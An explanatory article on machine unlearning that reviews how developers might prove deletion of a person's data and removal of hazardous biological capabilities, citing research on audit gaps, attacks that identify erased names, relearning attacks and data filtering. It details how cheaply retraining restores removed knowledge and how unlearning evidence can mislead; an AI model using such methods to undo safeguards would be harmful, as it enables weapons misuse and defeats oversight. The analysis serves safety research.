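If Odile checks these proofs, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of deceiving her about the steps they cover. But they can prove that the developer ran the agreed program without proving that the model has forgotten her, because the program can be an approximate one. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, subtracts the weight changes that came directly from her data but leaves the influence those changes had on later training steps.

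The protocol also identifies each record by the user who supplied it. If a newspaper supplied the same photograph, that copy counts as a different record, and Odile's proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't show that the developer deleted her files from its disks, or that the chatbot in the app runs on the committed model.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than a modern image or language model. Burin's developer also can't apply the protocol to Burin 4 retroactively, because it has no proofs from the original training.

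### The log-probability gap

Tiwary and colleagues propose evidence that a language model developer can produce much more easily. They argue that researchers judge unlearning by how well the model forgets, what it retains, and whether outsiders can detect the deleted records, but not by whether the developer can give the user evidence of the deletion. They call this fourth criterion *auditability*.

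The developer compares the original model's probability for each token of an answer with the unlearned model's:

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If the original model gives "silicosis" a probability of 50% and the unlearned model gives it 0.1%, the gap in log probability is ln 500 ≈ 6.2. For an answer about another sculptor, the gap should be close to zero. The auditability score is the probability that a random item from the forget set has a larger gap than a random item from the retain set. A score of 1 means the gap separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

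For methods with poor separation, Tiwary and colleagues add a training step called GapWiden. It raises the gap for forgotten answers to at least 6 and keeps it near zero for retained ones. On a benchmark of news articles, the complete system raised the average auditability of eleven methods from 0.846 to 0.993, but the share of retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this drop to overlap between the forgotten and retained articles.

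A large gap shows that the developer changed how the model treats certain records, but not that the model forgot them. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained by gradient ascent to forget two of TOFU's invented authors, the auditability score was 0.983, but the model's answers still contained about 72% of the information they were supposed to lose.

GapWiden can also move a model away from the never-trained reference. If a chatbot that never saw Odile's data would guess "silicosis" 2% of the time, its gap from the original would be log 25 = 3.2. GapWiden would continue to a gap of 6, where the probability is about 0.12%. The edited model would be much less likely to name the disease than one that had never read about her.

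The developer calculates the gap using two models that Odile can't inspect. She could rely on the number only if an independent auditor repeated the calculation or the developer proved cryptographically that it was correct.

The second stage, GapVeil, causes a more serious problem for a removal claim because the original model still generates the answers and the unlearned model only rejects drafts. The evidence of deletion therefore applies to the unlearned model, not the one generating the answers.

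A developer using GapVeil could still claim that its chatbot doesn't reveal the diagnosis to people with ordinary accounts, if tests support this. It couldn't claim to have removed the diagnosis from the system's weights, and the "System" part of its claim would have to list the original model. GapVeil also wouldn't satisfy an order to stop using models trained on her data, because every customer's answer would come from such a model. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained either model's weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data, and that publishing weights edited this way would carry severe privacy risks.

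### When the edit reveals whom it protects

Evidence of a deletion can also reveal to strangers that someone asked for one. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for image models, an attacker may need only the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words to learn this. Their program, TRACER, doesn't generate any images.

The principle is easiest to see with UCE, which rewrites the matrices that process the prompt. Let ΔW be the difference between an edited matrix and the original, and c the text vector for a candidate name. The quantity

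‖ΔW c‖²

measures how much the edit changed the model's response to that name. It should be large for an erased name and small for one that the developer tried to preserve. TRACER combines this kind of evidence from every changed layer and corrects for features that many words have in common. It then picks the candidate that explains most of the change, looks for another that explains what remains, and stops when no candidate stands out.

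Deng and colleagues erased up to 20 everyday objects at a time and counted a test as successful only if TRACER identified exactly the objects erased. It succeeded at least 94% of the time with each of twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and every time on FLUX.1. A slower method, which compares pictures generated by the original and altered models, identified the erased object 82% of the time when ESD was used to erase just one.

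The experiments covered objects, artists' styles and explicit content, but not private individuals. Odile's name may be harder to identify because it is several tokens long and closely resembles her sister's. The attacker must also already have her name on the list, but a list of everyone in her town would be easy to compile.

TRACER can't analyse Burin 4 because its weights aren't public, but Burin 3's weights are. If the developer released a corrected Burin 3 with Odile erased, anyone with both versions could compare them to look for the names of the people erased. Finding Odile's name wouldn't reveal her silicosis, but it would suggest that she had asked to be removed. They could then try to recover her face from the corrected version or generate it with the original. Erasing many people at once, or adding invented names as decoys, might make her harder to pick out, but Deng and colleagues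 didn't test decoys.

A chatbot's answers can reveal whom it was made to forget. If it guesses at other carvers' illnesses but always refuses to discuss Odile's, the refusal suggests that the developer has treated her differently. Tiwary and colleagues measured how well an outsider who sees only the answers could tell deleted authors from invented ones that the model had never encountered. Given one of each at random, the outsider would correctly pick the deleted author up to 87% of the time without GapVeil, depending on the method. With GapVeil, the rate was still between 61% and 65%, compared with 50% for chance.

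The removal claim itself may be the worst leak. The testable claim about Burin 4 names Odile, her trade and her disease, and the developer published the test prompts. Every reader would learn the fact she wanted to hide, though this kind of disclosure may do little harm when the claim is about a celebrity's face. The developer should give the full claim and prompts to Odile, the regulator and an independent auditor, and publish only a version that doesn't identify her.

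## When the thing removed is a dangerous capability

Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights of its next chatbot, Burin 5, and claims that the model lacks knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Much of the test for forgetting a person still applies. The developer has to specify the version and the testers' access, reword the questions, test copies with rounded weights and check what else the model has lost. But a capability has no clear boundary, the attackers may be determined and well funded, and nobody can recall the weights if the claim is wrong. Publishing the test prompts could also do far more harm than publishing prompts that reveal one woman's illness.

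### How a capability differs from a fact

Odile's diagnosis is a single fact that the model has either learned or must guess, whereas knowledge useful for a weapon rests on ordinary biology that the model needs for other work. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, and that where the overlap is large, there may be no way to separate the two cleanly. A capable model might also work out some of the missing material from harmless textbooks, so deleting every dangerous document would not guarantee that the ability is gone.

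For a fact about Odile, a relearning attack is evidence of memory only if the retraining data doesn't contain the answer, as in Deeb and Roger's design. But someone who retrains Burin 5 to help with a weapon ends up with a dangerous model whether the knowledge was hidden in the weights or came from the retraining data. The tester should still record what the attacker had to supply, because it helps show how hard the attack is.

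A low failure rate is also less reassuring. If Burin 5 gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone running their own copy has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000. One such answer does not give them a weapon, and a novice may not recognize it among thousands of wrong ones. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which leaves little opportunity to learn from failures. By contrast, if Burin 4 fails a quarterly test, the developer can withdraw its claim about Odile and try again.

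Testers can't publish everything they try. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released the models and code from *Deep Ignorance* but withheld the documents they had filtered out of the training data. Outsiders therefore need another way to check a claim. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss secure processors that run only code both sides have approved, so that an evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions. The same hardware could help confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a hostile state, and that poor questions would weaken even a secure test.

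### Why a low WMDP score is weak evidence

Much of the evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark introduced in the same paper as RMU. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions are stand-ins that test knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves. Researchers usually report the WMDP score alongside the score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, to show what else the model has lost.

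*ICCU* (2026) notes that the material behind a dangerous capability, unlike TOFU's invented authors, is spread through a model's main training data. Retraining a large model without that material would cost far too much, so *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a score of 25% in place of the score of a model never trained on it. The paper acknowledges that such a model would probably score at least 25%.

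The real figure could be a good deal higher. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed the rest, it would score

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 = 30%.

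O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on multiple-choice biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. A score of exactly 25% may mean that the model has also lost harmless knowledge, or that the edit has broken its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

A low score also doesn't show that anything has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs. The method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The weights were unchanged, so anyone who ran the model without the method would get the original answers. Editing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either,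 as Anthropic's test of 23 unlearned models showed.

An average score can also hide knowledge that an attacker needs. If Burin 5 can answer 50 of the 1,273 biology questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores about 27.9%, which looks close to chance. But those 50 questions might all concern the same difficult problem.

The benchmark's training texts don't match its questions well. *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions had any keyword from the correct answer in the texts that researchers use as the forget set, and many of those matches were coincidences. A method could remove everything in the texts and leave much of the tested knowledge in place. WMDP tests whether a model can recall facts, but O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

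### How easily the knowledge returns

Relearning has repeatedly restored hazardous knowledge after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier safeguards and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps.

The most detailed comparisons use harmless substitutes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving biology. They compared RMU with filtering, which removes the material from the data before training. At first, the RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so a test without retraining would have ranked it as the safest. When they trained the models on medical papers, the RMU model's error fell almost immediately. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed one-thirteenth as much text to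 return to the original level as a model trained with medical words and phrases removed.

Some unlearning methods resist relearning better than others, but they can damage the model. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods at nearly the same WMDP score. One designed to resist relearning left the model with an MMLU score of 41.4%, while another left it with 53.5%.

An unlearning method that works on one model may fail on another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested RMU on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a score that combines forgetting with retained ability. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, RMU scored no better than the unedited model. Their own method did best on three of the models but scored zero on Llama 3.1, which suggests that it had reduced the model's general ability to the level of random guessing.

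### Never teaching the material

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether ignorance lasts longer if the model never learns the material. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats.
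2. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.
3. For the strong filter, the researchers removed every flagged document. For the weak filter, they let a classifier rescue some harmless documents in the final phase of training.
4. They replaced the removed text with other text, so that every model trained on the same amount.

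Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one that had undergone *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering looked slightly better and brought the score down to chance. The difference was much larger under further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after training. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' scores.

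Ten thousand steps is more than earlier safeguards withstood, but few compared with training a model. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs $50, if the attacker already has suitable text.

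Getting the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues say WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and suggest that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A search tool could supply such text automatically. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring if the person can find a paper but can't understand it. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. No combination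 withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

The experiment has other limits. The models were weak for their size, and the researchers stopped training them once they reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers also tried to suppress the knowledge further by teaching the model false biology, but this failed and often raised its score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

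Filtering may leave traces in specialized biology models too. Evo 2's developers trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans. Yet *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal activity contained information about how virulent a virus is. The paper compared Evo 2 with a general-purpose language model, so the result doesn't show how much more of this information an unfiltered Evo 2 would have contained.

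Maiwald and colleagues trained matching models to predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing the viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But most of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from a single virus family, so the average overstated the effect on the others. Training the filtered models on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

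### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

A filter has to find the dangerous documents, and it makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the classifier in Deep Ignorance, when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, is right about only 44% of those it flags. Their own method, *selective gradient masking*, trains on everything but confines the dangerous knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can delete:

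1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the target subject. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
3. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
4. Uncertain text can change all the weights.
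5. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved weights have learned the subject from labelled text, unlabelled text about it mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled (about 144 million tokens), the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

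Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of a normal model took 92 million tokens of biology text. It took the same amount for a model trained on strictly filtered data, 85 million for one trained on more loosely filtered data, and only 13 million for one edited with RMU. Their method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Their models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so they measured how well the models predicted biology text instead. The researchers expect their method, like filtering, to be weak against information supplied in the prompt.

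Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could run the full model for approved laboratories and remove the virology module for everyone else. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and its effect lasted better under retraining than that of unlearning. With half the labels missing, removing a module worked much better than filtering. The model then predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as a normal model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

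That 60% is still a lot of skill, although some of it is general knowledge of language. The retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the removed knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Moving knowledge appears to be harder after a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method meant to move hazardous knowledge into new, removable sections of an existing model. After the researchers removed these sections, the model still answered 64.3% of WMDP questions correctly, and they needed a separate cleanup step for the hazardous knowledge that remained.

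### Stating a claim as a cost

These experiments suggest a more useful claim than "Burin 5 has no dangerous knowledge". The developer can say how much it costs to make the model dangerous, and compare this with the cost of teaching a model that never had the knowledge:

relative cost = T(edited model) / T(never-taught model)

Here T is the smallest amount of training that brings a model to the performance of the original, unprotected one. A ratio of 1 means that starting from the edited model saves an attacker no training. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, RMU's ratio was 13/92 = 0.14, so the attacker saved 86% of the training.

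The ratio can also be greater than 1. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for occasional steps of gradient ascent throughout training. Their largest model had about a billion parameters. The table compares the two experiments, with document filtering as the never-taught reference in each:

| Experiment | Method | Tokens needed to recover | Relative cost |
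|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| | Strict document filtering | 92 million | 1 |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| | Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| | Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

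RMU's two ratios are compatible because in the biology experiment it had to hide knowledge the model already had, while in the medical experiment it was added to a filtered model.

A ratio far above 1 is welcome for a weapon, though for Odile it would be a sign that the model still treats her differently from a stranger. But even 20 times a tiny amount of training can be very little. Undoing Glarou and Jaggi's best protection took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model had been trained on. The developer therefore has to report the absolute amount of training as well as the ratio.

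The number of tokens needed to undo a removal depends heavily on the test. Document filtering took 0.10 million tokens to undo in one experiment and 92 million in the other, because the models, subjects and attacks differed. The result also depends on which ability is measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical papers, but on medical exam questions, their best model ended the longest attack no better protected than the one trained with single tokens removed. A claim about Burin 5 should use a test as close as possible to the feared ability and report how many tokens an attacker needs to reach several levels of performance.

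The developer could write:

> We and two outside teams tried to restore Burin 5's knowledge of the topics on a confidential list held by the regulator. An attack succeeded if the restored model matched our unprotected model on a private test. The cheapest successful attack used $40,000 of computing power and text that cost $150,000 to prepare. The same attack on a model that was never taught these topics used $42,000 of computing power and the same text. We don't know whether a cheaper attack exists.

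A tester can find only an upper limit on the cost of restoring the removed knowledge. Someone more skilled may do it for less, and chips and training methods will improve after the weights are public. Once one attacker has paid to restore the knowledge, they can also publish the retrained weights for everyone else to download for free.

An attacker can also choose another model. If a public model of similar ability already has the knowledge, they don't need to spend $190,000 on Burin 5. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a release adds to what already exists. They warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

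### One safeguard among several

The report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that unlearning can make models substantially safer but has so far been hard to do robustly. It describes filtering as ten times more effective than later defences at preventing harmful retraining, though filtering may also weaken beneficial abilities, and says it is still uncertain how well safeguards for open models work in practice. The studies published since February 2026 support this assessment. Filtering and removable modules have compared well with unlearning in larger models and new subjects, but Maiwald and colleagues' result shows that even filtering may cost less than $80 to undo.

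There is still a good case for unlearning when customers can't access the weights. It takes far less computing power than training a new model, and a developer can use it to address a danger discovered after training. It may also stop a casual user who gets past the other safeguards. Suppose a filter on a chatbot's answers misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the model can still answer 10% of dangerous requests after unlearning. If the two safeguards fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets a useful answer. But they may both fail on the same unusual wording, so the developer has to test them together.

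Publishing the weights removes most of this protection. An attacker can delete the filter, and a short round of training may undo the unlearning. Even an honest user could undo it by accident, as happened with circuit breaking and the Wikipedia articles. Closed models are also at some risk because someone could steal the weights.

A developer that wants to rely on unlearning also has to be clear about what it is arguing. Stelling and colleagues describe a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In one common form, an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If Burin 5 answers dangerous questions again after a few hundred steps of training, that argument fails for anyone who has the weights. The developer could still make a *control argument*, claiming that other measures prevent harm even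 if the model has the capability. But then it needs evidence that those measures work, including that customers can't retrain the model and thieves can't copy it.
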